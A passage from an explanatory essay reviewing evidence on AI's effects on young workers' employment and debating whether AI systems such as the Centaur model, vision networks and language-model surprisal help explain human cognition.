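
The most detailed evidence on jobs comes from the payroll company ADP. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used its records to follow 3.5 to 5 million American employees each month until June 2026. The paper ranked occupations by how much of the work a language model could do or help with, and divided them into five groups.

They found no sign of widespread job losses. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment at these firms grew by about 6%, and by about 4% in the occupations most exposed to AI.

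People aged 22 to 25 did worse. Their employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and rose by about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the exposed groups was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 is 19% less than 1.10). Older workers showed no such gap. Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them, and the adjustment did not show up in basic pay.

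It isn't clear how much of this AI caused. Fortune (2026) reports that economists at Google blamed interest rates, which rose sharply in 2022. That explanation looks weak, because the gap kept widening long after rates peaked, and the gap barely changes when Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjust for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates.

Education is a more serious difficulty. Without any adjustment, young people's employment grew about 18 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation cuts this gap to 9 points. Also adjusting for interest rates and working from home cuts it to 8, which chance could explain. Graduate jobs may have done badly for reasons unrelated to AI. But AI may be good at the written, standardised knowledge that universities teach, in which case the adjustment would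 hide part of its effect. Employment in the exposed and unexposed occupations had also diverged earlier, during the pandemic, and the gap is smaller in national surveys than in ADP's records.

Evidence from other countries is mixed too. According to a brief from SIEPR, a Stanford policy institute, researchers found similar effects on hiring in Britain, starting in 2022. That is rather early for AI to be the main cause, since ChatGPT only came out on November 30 that year. In the Danish study of chatbots, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found no significant effect on pay or recorded hours in any of the eleven occupations they studied. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers have reached a range of results using different data and methods.

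### Are the losses where AI automates?

If Brynjolfsson's distinction between automation and augmentation is useful, young people's jobs should have suffered most where people use AI to automate. To test this, he and his colleagues used the Anthropic Economic Index, which tracks what people do with the company's model, Claude.

The index uses Claude to sort a sample of conversations. Claude matches each one to a task on the US government's list for each occupation, then classifies how the person is working. If the person hands over a whole task, or only passes back error messages until the result works, the conversation counts as automation. If the person refines a draft with Claude, asks it to explain something or has it check their own work, it counts as augmentation. Augmentation made up 57% of conversations in Anthropic's first report, in early 2025. The share fell to 47% later that year,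 then rose to 52% in a 2026 edition cited by Kulveit and colleagues.

The losses were concentrated where people used Claude to automate. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared occupations on automation, augmentation and total use of Claude together. Employment of people aged 22 to 25 grew about 10 percentage points less where the share of automation was one standard deviation higher. The link was weaker for older workers. Occupations with more augmentation had slightly faster employment growth among workers over 40 and no significant difference among the youngest. The result for automation held in later editions of the index, but the pattern for augmentation became less clear.

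This is better evidence for the distinction than most, but the measure is crude. It covers one company's product, and the March 2025 edition behind the main results included only the consumer app, not use by businesses that build Claude into their own software. Total use also tends to be higher where the share of automation is higher. Occupations in the most automated group each accounted for an average of 0.73% of conversations, compared with 0.05% for those in the least automated group. The comparison allows for total use but can't separate it perfectly from automation.

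A conversation with Claude also gives little evidence of what happens to jobs. An accountant who has Claude write an entire spreadsheet formula has automated a task, but may use the time saved to advise a client. A manager who goes back and forth with Claude over a report is augmenting their own work, but the firm may have stopped hiring the junior staff who used to write first drafts.

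## Does a machine that behaves like people explain how people think?

A machine might behave exactly like a person without showing us how the person thinks. This matters to someone trying to understand the human mind, but not to an employer, who can use the machine without knowing how it reaches its answers. The claim that human-like AI will help us understand ourselves therefore needs evidence separate from any evidence that it raises productivity.

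### Understanding by building

The idea that building a thinking machine helps to explain thinking is nearly as old as AI. In the late 1950s, Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote the General Problem Solver (GPS), which they intended both as a theory of how people solve puzzles and as a way to solve them. GPS compared a puzzle's current state with the goal, picked a difference between them, and searched for a rule that would reduce it. If the rule couldn't be applied yet, meeting its conditions became the next goal.

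To check the program against human thinking, Newell and Simon asked volunteers to turn one logical expression into another, using a fixed list of rules, and to say aloud what they were thinking as they worked. The researchers then compared the transcript with a record of the program's steps, so a program that found the right answer by a different route would have done badly.

The mismatches were useful too. In a case Newell and Simon described in 1961, a student applied a rule to both halves of an expression, decided it should have been applied only to the left half, and went back to correct the step. GPS could not do this, so Newell and Simon knew one thing their theory was missing.

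This is the best case for understanding the mind by building programs. A psychologist can write that a person "notices the difference" without saying how, but a programmer has to specify that step before the program will run. The running program then makes detailed predictions that can be wrong in specific places. The method has limits, since people can't describe everything they do, such as how they recognise a friend's face, and logic puzzles are a small part of mental life. But it is meant to reproduce human-like inner workings, unlike most of the systems discussed so far.

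By 1973 Newell was worried that psychologists were collecting separate findings and small theories without combining them into a larger account. He wanted single programs that could account for many kinds of behaviour. Researchers have since built several, called cognitive architectures, and the best known are Soar and ACT-R. Each has a fixed set of parts, such as a memory with particular limits, that researchers have to work with when they model a new task.

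### Marr's three levels

In *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels of explanation for a system that processes information. The computational level concerns what problem the system solves, and why. The algorithmic level concerns how it represents the information and what steps it takes. The implementation level concerns the physical parts that carry out those steps.

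Two systems can match at one level and differ at the others. Jeffrey Bowers, a cognitive scientist at the University of Bristol, compares such systems to an analogue and a digital clock (O'Grady, 2025, *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind*). The table compares a pendulum clock with a digital one.

| Level | Pendulum clock | Digital clock |
|---|---|---|
| Computational | Tells the time of day | Tells the time of day |
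| Algorithmic | Represents the time as the angles of two hands, which gears turn at different speeds | Represents the time as a number, which goes up by one each second |
| Implementation | A weight, a pendulum and gears | A battery, a quartz crystal and a chip |

Unusual conditions and errors can reveal how something works when correct answers don't. If a pendulum clock and a quartz clock agreed for a year, someone who saw only the times they gave would learn nothing about how either one works. But in a warm room the pendulum gets longer and its clock runs slow, while the quartz clock hardly changes. Psychologists hurry people, distract them or overload their memory for much the same reason.

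Behavioural fit (how closely a model's answers, errors and response times match people's) can be evidence about the algorithmic level, but it is good evidence only if the tests include conditions in which different mechanisms would produce different behaviour.

### Is human-like cognition too hard to learn from data?

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), Iris van Rooij, Olivia Guest and colleagues accept that thinking may be a form of computation. But they reject "makeism", the belief that we can therefore remake human cognition on a computer, and that we would understand it if we did.

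They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has as many error-free examples of human behaviour as anyone could want and can use any learning method. The engineer must find a program, no longer than some limit, that behaves roughly like a person. The standard is deliberately low. Suppose *B* is the set of all possible behaviours and *Bₛ* is the set of those a person might show in situation *s*. The program has to choose something from *Bₛ* with a probability of at least

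|*Bₛ*|/|*B*| + *ε*

The fraction is the chance of success by picking at random, so the program has to beat guessing only by a small margin, *ε*.

Van Rooij and colleagues prove that no method can do this efficiently in general, given a standard assumption about which problems are hard. Such a method could also distinguish data that a short program generates perfectly from data that no short program predicts better than chance, a problem already known to be intractable. The time needed to solve an intractable problem grows extremely fast with its size. If a method takes 2ⁿ steps for a problem of size n, a machine doing a billion billion steps a second would need about 40,000 years for a problem of size 100. They conclude that any system that engineers produce this way must be a "decoy" that resembles human cognition only superficially.

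In a reply the same year, *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable*, Michael Guerzhoy argued that the proof depends on an unjustified assumption about the data. The proof covers examples that follow any pattern, however contrived, but human behaviour follows particular patterns, and learning systems have built-in tendencies that may suit those patterns. Similarly, Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved around 1990 that training a neural network with just three units is intractable in the worst case, yet engineers routinely train networks with billions of weights.

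Guerzhoy seems right that the proof doesn't show that human behaviour is one of the hard cases. But nobody has shown that it is an easy one either, and a system could still fit the behaviour researchers have sampled and fail elsewhere. Another part of the argument against makeism, which doesn't depend on the proof, is that even a perfect imitation might be as hard to understand as the original.

### How Centaur learned to predict people

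The largest attempt to fit human behaviour in psychological experiments is a model called Centaur, which Binz, Akata and colleagues presented in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (*Nature*, 2025). Taking up Newell's call for a unified theory, they argued that a model able to predict behaviour in any domain would be an important step towards one.

They began with a data set, Psych-101, which contains 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people in 160 experiments. The researchers rewrote each experiment as text by hand. Each transcript gives the instructions and then everything that happened to one person in one session. The transcript of a gambling task, for instance, records which slot machine the person chose each time and how many points they won or lost. Other experiments test memory or ask people to sort things into categories.

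Binz and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, on these transcripts. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on new material. They left its 70 billion weights alone and added small "adapters" beside them. If *X* is the input to one layer of the network and *W* is that layer's table of weights, the output changes from *XW* to

*XW* + *αXL*₁*L*₂

Here *L*₁ and *L*₂ are two narrow tables that training can change, and *α* scales their effect. A table of 8,192 by 8,192 has about 67 million weights, while its adapter has only about 131,000, in 8 columns of *L*₁ and 8 rows of *L*₂. Across the network, the adapters have 0.15% as many weights as the original model, or roughly ten adapter weights for every choice in the data.

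Training rewarded the model only for predicting what people chose, not the rest of the text. It took five days on a single graphics chip and went through the data once. Binz, Akata and colleagues reported in *Centaur* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, that longer training made the model overfit, meaning that it learned quirks of the training data. Centaur is therefore designed to behave like people and has an unusually human source of training, but nobody designed its inner workings to resemble a mind.

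### How well it predicts them

Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on 90% of the participants in each experiment and tested it on the other 10%. They scored each prediction by −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to what the person did. A perfect prediction scores 0, and giving each of two options a probability of 0.5 scores 0.69.

Centaur averaged 0.44, compared with 0.58 for Llama without the extra training and 0.56 for 14 older cognitive and statistical models, each designed for particular kinds of task. Centaur therefore typically gave a probability of about 64% to the choice people made, compared with 56% for Llama and 57% for the older models. It beat the older models in all but one of the experiments they covered.

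The researchers also tested Centaur on experiments that were missing from its training. One was a version of the "two-step task", which comes up often in arguments about Centaur. In the usual version, a player picks one of two spaceships. Each flies to its own planet 70% of the time and to the other planet 30% of the time. The player then picks an alien, who may give them treasure, and each alien's chance of doing so changes slowly. Suppose a ship goes to the less likely planet and the player finds treasure there. Someone who repeats choices that led to treasure will take the same ship again. Someone who uses a mental map will take the other ship, since it is more likely to reach that planet. People do a mixture of both.

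| Test | What was new to Centaur | Centaur | Llama | Older model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments from the training data | The people | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Two-step task | A story about magic carpets instead of spaceships | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Slot machines | A choice of three machines | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logic questions from a law school entrance test | The whole type of problem | 1.65 | 1.92 | None suitable |

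These results are impressive, as Russ Poldrack, a Stanford cognitive scientist who was not involved, said in The New York Times (2025). But the comparison favours Centaur in two ways. The researchers gave each older model the same settings for everyone, so it couldn't adjust to a person who learned unusually fast, whereas Centaur could infer this from the person's earlier choices in the transcript. For a task with three slot machines, they also used the older model's settings from a task with two, and it did little better than guessing, which would score 1.10.

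The comparison also left out the cognitive architectures Soar and ACT-R. In *Not Even Wrong*, Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) consider this a serious omission, because such architectures are the main existing attempt at what Centaur is supposed to achieve. Their point is fair, though several of them have worked on cognitive architectures and so have a stake in the question.

Predicting a person's next choice is easier than playing through a whole session, because the model is shown the person's actual earlier choices. Binz and colleagues therefore also had Centaur play through three kinds of experiment using only its own earlier choices. In one gambling task it scored 54.1 points on average, close to people's 52.8, and it explored unfamiliar options about as much as they did. In the two-step task, some of its runs looked like pure habit, some like pure planning and some like a mixture,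 as people's do.

The third experiment tested whether Centaur could predict human behaviour specifically. In an earlier study, volunteers predicted players' moves in simple games well when the players were people, but struggled when a program produced the moves. Centaur was right 64% of the time about human players and 35% about the artificial ones. Marcel Binz told The New York Times that this means Centaur has picked up on something important for human cognition.

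### Response times and brain scans

People usually take longer to choose when the options are evenly matched. Binz and colleagues used this regularity, known as Hick's law, to test Centaur against nearly 4 million response times. For each choice they calculated how evenly Centaur spread its probabilities over the options, then used that number to predict how long the person took. The resulting statistical model accounted for 87% of the variation in response times, compared with 75% using Llama and 77% using the older models.

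The correlation is real, but Centaur itself doesn't take longer to make hard choices. The measure is calculated entirely from its choice probabilities, so in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) consider the correlation little more than a restatement of how well Centaur predicts choices. It doesn't explain why people take the time they do.

The brain-scan result is the only direct evidence about inner workings. Binz and colleagues recorded the activity inside Centaur as it read the sessions of 94 people who had done the two-step task while being scanned. They then fitted a statistical model to predict activity in each region of each person's brain from the network's activity. Centaur gave better predictions than Llama at every layer they compared, even though its training included no brain data. In a separate test with five people reading sentences,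 the improvement in the correlation was only 0.007 and wasn't statistically significant at any single layer.

Orr and colleagues argue that this shows much less than it seems to. Anyone doing the task has to register which option they chose and whether it was rewarded, so both a brain and a good predictor will contain that information. A flexible enough statistical model can then translate from one to the other. In Marr's terms, the two are alike at the computational level because they solve the same problem, but they could still solve it by different steps. The improvement over Llama has a similarly simple explanation, since Centaur had learned to track what matters for people's choices.

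### How Centaur helped to improve a simpler theory

Binz and colleagues best answer the charge that Centaur explains nothing with a case study in which they used it to find an explanation. They chose an experiment in which people decided between two products that four experts had rated good (1) or bad (0). The experts were right 90%, 80%, 70% and 60% of the time. Psychologists had proposed three strategies: weighting each rating by the expert's accuracy, counting the good ratings equally, or following the most accurate expert who rated the products differently.

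The researchers first asked another language model, DeepSeek-R1, to read the data and suggest how people were deciding. One suggestion was that people count the good ratings and consult the best expert only if there is a tie. When the researchers turned this rule into a formula, it fitted the data better than the three existing strategies. They measured fit with the Akaike information criterion, which penalizes extra adjustable settings and gives better fits lower scores. The new rule scored 181.7 and Centaur scored 72.5, so people's choices were clearly more predictable than the rule implied.

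They then looked at the choices that Centaur predicted well and the rule predicted badly. In all of them, people picked the product with fewer good ratings because a better expert liked it. For example, one person preferred a product that experts 1 and 4 rated good to one that experts 2, 3 and 4 rated good. The researchers therefore replaced the strict rule with a blend, in which a product's score was *σ* times its score under "follow the best expert" plus (1 − *σ*) times its number of good ratings, where *σ* is between 0 and 1.

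"Follow the best expert" gives the four experts weights of 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, so the preferred product scores 1.125 and the other 0.875. On number of good ratings, they score 2 and 3. The blend favours the person's choice if

0.25*σ* − (1 − *σ*) > 0

which is true when *σ* is above 0.8. The blended theory scored 71.7, about the same as Centaur, with a formula that fits on one line.

This is a good use of a model that nobody understands. Researchers used Centaur to find how much of the behaviour was predictable and where the simple theory went wrong, then worked out why themselves. Earlier studies that did this each needed a very large experiment to train a separate predictor, while this experiment had fewer than 100 participants.

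The result needs to be tested on new people, though. Binz and colleagues used only participants they had kept out of Centaur's training, probably fewer than ten, and they scored the revised theory on the same choices they had used to revise it.

They also conclude that people combine mental shortcuts instead of weighing up all the ratings, but this doesn't follow. The blend is mathematically the same as giving the experts weights of 1, 1 − 0.5*σ*, 1 − 0.75*σ* and 1 − 0.875*σ* and adding up the ratings, so someone who considers all four experts but trusts the first one much more would make identical choices. The study counts against the particular weights that the earlier theory assumed, but even a theory this simple can match people's choices without showing which process they use.

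### Does Centaur have human limits?

Binz and colleagues expected a hostile reception. In their paper, they recalled a warning that specialists would greet any unified model with an "attack of the killer bees". Some of the later criticism was harsh, but much of it included tests.

Bowers and his colleagues tried Centaur on tasks where human limits are well known. People can usually repeat back about seven digits, but O'Grady reports that Centaur could recall up to 256. The researchers also prompted it to give response times of one millisecond, far too short for a person to see what is on the screen.

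Neither result is surprising given how the model works. The digits stay in its input, where its attention mechanism can access any of them, and it generates response times the same way it generates any other text. Psych-101 includes experiments on how many digits people can remember, so Centaur was trained on plenty of examples of people reaching their limit. It learned to predict their results without acquiring the memory limit that causes them.

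In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, Bowers, Puebla and colleagues (2025) conclude that Centaur lacks the most basic constraints on human thinking. They also argue that even if it did behave like a person in such tests, it isn't clear what we would learn from that. But they praise Psych-101 as a valuable resource.

Orr and colleagues also argue that a theory should rule some results out. No serious theory of memory allows people to remember long lists of words better than short ones, or allows memories to become easier to recall as time passes. They think the method behind Centaur could fit such data just as well, if someone supplied them. Binz could reply that the finished model did badly at predicting artificial players, so it doesn't fit everything. But it did badly because of the examples it had learned from, and it would presumably have learned to predict the artificial players if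 it had been trained on them instead. A theory with a built-in memory limit would be wrong if people turned out not to have the limit, but it is hard to say what finding would show Centaur to be wrong in this way.

### Does it follow the task or the pattern of choices?

A person in an experiment reads the instructions and tries to do what they ask. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested whether Centaur's predictions depend on the instructions too. They used the four tasks on which it had predicted people best, and changed the text in three ways:

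- They removed the instructions but kept the record of what happened.
- They replaced the instructions with an order to press J every time, whatever else the text contained.
- They removed everything except the list of keys that the person had pressed.

Centaur still predicted people's behavior better than the older cognitive models on all four tasks when given no instructions or false ones, and on two of the tasks when given only the list of keys. Liu and Ding conclude that it doesn't really understand the instructions and relies on superficial patterns in the data.

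The false instructions are weaker evidence than they seem. The text still showed a person pressing other keys, so anyone predicting the next press would soon realise that the person was not following the instructions. Centaur also did significantly worse in all three conditions than with the original text, so the instructions and context did matter. The list of keys is stronger evidence because it contains no information about the task. Centaur must have used regularities in the presses themselves, such as a tendency to repeat the last choice or to alternate.

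Xie and Zhu reach a similar conclusion in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*. They separated information about the task from the history of choices. Centaur beat the older models even without the task information, but in some other tasks it did worse than those models when it lacked the history.

Such habits are part of human behaviour, and a complete theory should include them. But a model can score well by reproducing them without explaining why people choose as they do. Suppose a woman playing two slot machines repeats her last choice 80% of the time and gradually settles on the better machine. A model that always gives an 80% chance that she will repeat her last choice would score 0.50, compared with 0.69 for guessing (lower is better). If the model played by itself, however, it would switch between the machines without ever learning which is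 better, and in the long run would spend about half its time on each.

So it matters whether Centaur can stand in for a participant. Binz and colleagues suggest that researchers could try out experiments on it before recruiting people, to see which design gives the clearest result. In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025), Sabrina Namazova and colleagues agreed that Centaur predicts people's choices well, but found that the behaviour it generates by itself differs systematically from people's. It had passed Binz and colleagues' own tests of its generated behaviour in three experiments, so it may do well in some tasks and badly in others. A researcher planning a new experiment wouldn't know in advance whether Centaur would simulate people well in it.

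### Can less human-like systems fit as well?

Da Pelo and colleagues' framework, LAPITHS, combines a score for how plausible a system is as a model of the mind with an attempt to match the system's results by other means.

The score has three parts, each between 0 and 1. Centaur gets 0.96 for matching human performance on the two-step task, 0.37 for generality, because it can't see or move, and 0.17 for structure. Structure has half the total weight, so the overall score is 0.42. The structure score depends on whether Centaur has the parts included in theories of human learning for this task. Da Pelo and colleagues credit it with keeping information in memory between steps, but give it no credit for a human-sized memory limit, for updating its estimates after each reward, or for planning with an explicit map of where the ships go.

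The exact figure means little because it depends on the weights the researchers chose when calculating it. When they varied these by 30%, the result ranged from 0.32 to 0.51. They also judged Centaur's structure from its general design. They count it as unable to update its estimates because its network weights stay fixed during the task, but a network can keep a running estimate in its internal activity without changing those weights. Researchers would have to examine that activity to find out whether Centaur does this.

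For the other half of LAPITHS, Da Pelo and colleagues took five ordinary language models, none trained on Psych-101, and let them look up information about the rewards in the two-step task. The best, Llama 4 Maverick, scored about 0.54, where lower is better, and the others scored 0.55 to 0.58. Centaur scored 0.51 and the older cognitive model 0.61. The argument is that if models can do nearly as well as Centaur when there is no special reason to think they resemble the mind, a good fit is not evidence of human-like inner workings.

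The conclusion is sound, but the experiment adds little to it. Da Pelo and colleagues estimated probabilities by asking each model the same question 150 times, whereas Binz and colleagues read them directly from Centaur, so the scores aren't strictly comparable. More seriously, the good scores seem to have depended on information about rewards on the current trial, which people playing the game don't have when they choose. When the researchers removed that information in a control test, the scores of the two models they report worsened to 0.67 and 0.69, about the same as guessing.

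### When behavioural fit counts as explanation

Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026), in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, propose four stages for judging the value of a match between a model and people. They mention Centaur only briefly, as an example of a model that covers many findings, but the stages are easy to apply to it.

| Stage | What researchers have to do | How far Centaur has got |
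|---|---|---|
| 1. Adapt the task | Give the model a version that makes the same demands as the original | Good for choices between described gambles, doubtful for tasks that depend on seeing or timing |
| 2. State the link | Specify which output of the model corresponds to which human measurement | Clear for choices, inconsistent for response times |
| 3. Compare with people | Check the conditions that separate rival theories, as well as the average | Excellent on average, poor on some known human limits |
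| 4. Compare models | Change one feature at a time to find out which ones the match depends on | Some comparisons, but few that test a theory of the mind |

The go/no-go task shows the difficulty at stage 1. People press a button when they see one colour and hold back when they see another, and the hard part is stopping a movement that has become automatic. Centaur reads the name of a colour and predicts a word, so it has no movement to stop. Orr and colleagues suggest giving people the same text Centaur gets. If they behaved differently from the original participants, the two versions could hardly be testing the same mental process.

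Response times show why stage 2 matters. Centaur matches people well if we estimate its response times from how evenly it spreads probability across the possible choices. But the response times it writes out can be as short as a millisecond, which is too fast for a person. Shah and colleagues warn that a strong match under one way of linking a model's output to human behavior may vanish under another, so any claim that a model resembles people is partly a claim about the link.

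At stage 3, a model can have an excellent average score over nearly a million test choices and still get the few that matter wrong. Psychologists design experiments around particular contrasts, such as the rare spaceship journey that distinguishes habit from planning, and a model could miss these while predicting the common journeys well. Centaur's mixture of habit and planning in the two-step task is therefore better evidence than its average score of 0.44. Its recall of 256 digits is equally informative evidence against it.

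Shah and colleagues add stage 4 because they consider a match in a single model to be, at most, a proof of possibility. Binz and colleagues did compare Centaur with Llama and showed that training on human choices improves the predictions. They also trained a smaller version, which performed worse on unfamiliar experiments. But training on 10 million choices from other people's experiments is not part of any psychological theory of why people think as they do.

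A more useful comparison would vary something people might have. Binz and colleagues suggest training networks of different designs from scratch on Psych-101. Suppose researchers left out every experiment on remembering digits and trained two networks that differed only in that one had a small, fading memory. If only that network began to fail at around seven digits, and it made the same kinds of mistakes as people, the memory limit would help explain why people fail there. But fading memory could easily make a network less like people, as it did in the language models described earlier, which learned language better than ordinary ones but became worse at predicting how long people take to read.

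## What have AI systems not built as models of the mind taught us about it?

Centaur resembles people because its designers trained it on people's choices. Most AI systems are built for other purposes, such as labelling photographs or writing text, so if one resembles a brain, the resemblance needs explaining. And if a system does something people do but lacks some part of the mind, that counts against any theory in which that part is essential to the task. Scientists have used ordinary AI systems in both ways, mainly to study vision, reading and how children learn language.

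### A network that predicted brain cells

When a monkey or a person looks at a chair, signals pass through a series of areas in the brain. Cells in the early areas respond to edges, while cells at the end, in the inferior temporal (IT) cortex, respond to objects at many sizes and positions. Before 2014, neuroscientists could predict the early areas' responses to a new picture much better than IT's.

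In *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex* (2014), Yamins, Hong and colleagues showed monkeys 5,760 pictures of animals, boats, chairs and other objects, at various angles and against unrelated backgrounds, and recorded from 168 sites in their IT cortex. They then gave the same pictures to thousands of convolutional networks. For each site, they fitted a weighted sum of a network's units to the site's responses to some of the pictures, and used it to predict the responses to the rest.

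Networks that were better at telling the objects apart predicted the cells' responses better. The correlation was 0.78 among networks that the researchers had chosen for their skill at recognition, without using brain recordings. They then used pictures of quite different objects to develop a stronger network, which predicted 48.5% of the explainable variation in the IT responses, nearly twice as much as the best earlier model. Its middle layers predicted responses in the area that feeds into IT.

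This suggested that IT works as it does because a layered system may need to represent objects in roughly this way to recognise them. A hypothetical model given every picture's correct category predicted the cells less well than the network did, so having the right answers wasn't enough. But convolutional networks borrow some of their structure from the visual cortex, so the resemblance was partly planned. Networks that learned without labels have also predicted these cells well, so recognising objects may not be the only task that produces cells like these.

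### Better at recognition, no better as a model

For some years, networks that recognised objects better also predicted brain activity better. *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models of inferotemporal visual cortex* (Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2023) tested 135 networks on recordings from two monkeys and found that the trend had reversed. One network labelled 74.3% of the photographs correctly on ImageNet, a standard test, and another labelled 84.9%, but they predicted the cells' activity equally well. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) put the turning point at about 70% ImageNet accuracy, using a widely used set of recordings.

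The more accurate networks seem to rely on different parts of a picture than people do. In an online game, people marked the parts that would help a computer recognise the object. Linsley and colleagues compared these marks with the pixels that most affected each network's decision. The closest network captured about half of the variation in the human marks, and more accurate networks matched them less closely because they made more use of backgrounds and even watermarks. Using the background can be a sensible way to label photographs, since a picture with a lot of water is more likely to show a boat than a sofa.

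In the 2023 study, the researchers also trained six networks to rely on the parts of pictures that people had marked. These networks predicted the activity of the monkeys' cells significantly better than the best of the other networks, and the extra training didn't make them worse at recognition. A network can therefore be highly accurate and still match the brain well. The extra training used people's judgments about pictures but no brain data, so more human-like training made the networks' inner workings more brain-like.

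Comparing finished networks from many developers has a drawback, because they differ in lots of ways at once. Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, trained more than 600 networks under controlled conditions instead. In their results, the match with the brain levelled off rather than declining, while the match between the networks' mistakes and those of primates kept improving. They summarised this in two formulas:

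brain match = 0.48 − 0.55*C*^−0.16

behaviour match = 1 − 1.4*C*^−0.06

A perfect match would score 1. *C* is the computation used in training, in units of 10¹³ operations. The table shows the formulas' predictions.

| Operations in training | Brain match | Behaviour match |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| 10²¹ | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| 10²⁴ | 0.47 | 0.69 |

The last row is an extrapolation, and behaviour approaches a perfect match extremely slowly. A match of 0.9 would take about 10³² operations, far more than any training run so far has used. Still, the formulas show that a network's mistakes can keep becoming more like those of primates after its internal workings have almost stopped becoming more similar to theirs.

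*Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf, 2026) found the same levelling off in eight sets of recordings, from electrodes in monkeys to scans of people. However, the scores rose most when more brain data was used to fit the link between network and brain. Some of the apparent gap may therefore come from the measurement rather than the networks.

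### Good predictions from the wrong features

Even a high similarity score may be weak evidence that a network processes images as the brain does. *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues, 2022) describes a network trained on photographs with small added patches of pixels that gave away the category, so it could label the pictures from the patches alone. Researchers then compared which pictures the network and a monkey's IT cortex each represented as similar. With the patches in certain positions, the network matched the monkey as well as networks trained on ordinary photographs did.

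The researchers had to choose those positions with the monkey's responses in mind, so we shouldn't expect this to happen often by accident. But a similar problem arises because shape and texture go together in ordinary photographs. If a picture shows a cat's outline filled with elephant skin, people usually call it a cat, while many networks call it an elephant. We can't detect this difference from a score averaged over ordinary pictures, because cats in those pictures have both the shape and the fur of a cat.

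Bowers and colleagues conclude that researchers should judge networks by controlled experiments like the one with the cat, and say that networks explain almost none of psychologists' findings about vision. The reply *Neither hype nor gloom do DNNs justice* (2023) accepts that a successful model must explain such experiments but argues that it should also predict observational data.

Recent work makes the scores look even less informative. *Beyond Prediction Accuracy* (2026) describes cases where a trained network and one with random weights predicted human brain responses about equally well, though they captured different aspects of those responses. In *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026), the best networks predicted responses in almost every region of a person's visual cortex at least as well as another person's brain did. It is hard to believe that a network sees more like a person than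 another person does, so the score must be missing some differences between networks and brains.

### How surprising is the next word?

Psychologists who study reading have found a different use for language models. People read a word faster when they expect it, and a language model gives a probability for every possible next word. The usual measure is *surprisal*, the negative logarithm of the word's probability:

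surprisal = −log₂ *p*

*To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (Oh and Linzen, 2025) gives the example of a sentence that begins "I purchased a". Suppose the probability of "banana" is 1 in 64 and the probability of "cassowary" (a large flightless bird) is 1 in 1,048,576. Since 64 is 2⁶ and 1,048,576 is 2²⁰, the surprisals are 6 bits and 20 bits. Reading time rises roughly linearly with surprisal. If each bit added 3 milliseconds, "cassowary" would take 42 milliseconds longer to read than "banana", apart from any effect of its length.

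The older method was to ask people to complete the sentence and count their answers. This works for likely words, but it would take millions of volunteers to find out how much less likely "cassowary" is than some other rare word. A language model computes this immediately. Researchers can then check whether its surprisals help predict how long people look at each word, or how long they wait before pressing a key to see the next one.

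Until about 2020, models that were better at predicting text were also better at predicting reading times. From about 2022, studies of more powerful models found that those better at predicting text were worse at predicting reading times. In *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal* (2023), Byung-Doh Oh and William Schuler found that most models predicted reading times best after about two billion tokens of training, and got worse with more. At 1.3 tokens per word, that is about 1.5 billion words, a tiny fraction of what today's models train on but at least fifteen times what a child has encountered by the age of twelve.

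Oh and Linzen think the newer models remember too much. In the sentence "Elvis Presley was born in the city of Tupelo", a model that has memorised this fact might give "Tupelo" a probability of 1 in 2, or 1 bit of surprisal. For a reader who doesn't know where Elvis was born, it might be 1 in 1,024, or 10 bits. The model would predict that this reader passes quickly over a word that slows them down. Models also have near-perfect access to all the earlier text, so they can predict the return of a minor character whom most readers of a long Russian novel have forgotten.

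Oh and Linzen therefore want researchers to build language models that are "less superhuman". They suggest training on less text, weakening the model's access to earlier words, and removing facts that most readers don't know. They also want training to give some credit for words close in meaning to the right one, since a reader who has never heard of Tupelo may still expect the name of a city.

The evidence for these changes is mixed. In several studies, making a model concentrate on recent words improved its predictions of reading times, but the fading-memory experiment described earlier had the opposite result. Oh and Linzen call the existing evidence preliminary. They propose testing what readers know as well as how fast they read, which would show directly whether "Tupelo" slows only the people who didn't expect it.

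A model that predicts human behavior poorly can still help us understand the mind. People stumble over "The old man the boat" because they read "man" as a noun until they discover that it is the verb. Language models predict only mild difficulty there. If their word probabilities are close to readers' own, the unexpectedness of a word can't fully explain why people stumble. Readers probably also have trouble giving up their first interpretation, which a model may not need to do if it can keep several open.

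### Do children need inborn grammar?

To turn "The dog that is barking is hungry" into a question, an English speaker moves the second "is" to the front and asks "Is the dog that is barking hungry?" A child might have guessed that the rule was to move the first "is", but children hardly ever make the mistake that would produce, "Is the dog that barking is hungry?" The linguist Noam Chomsky argued that children hear too few sentences like this to work out the right rule, so they must be born expecting grammar to depend on how phrases fit together and not simply on word order. Linguists call this the argument from the poverty of the stimulus.

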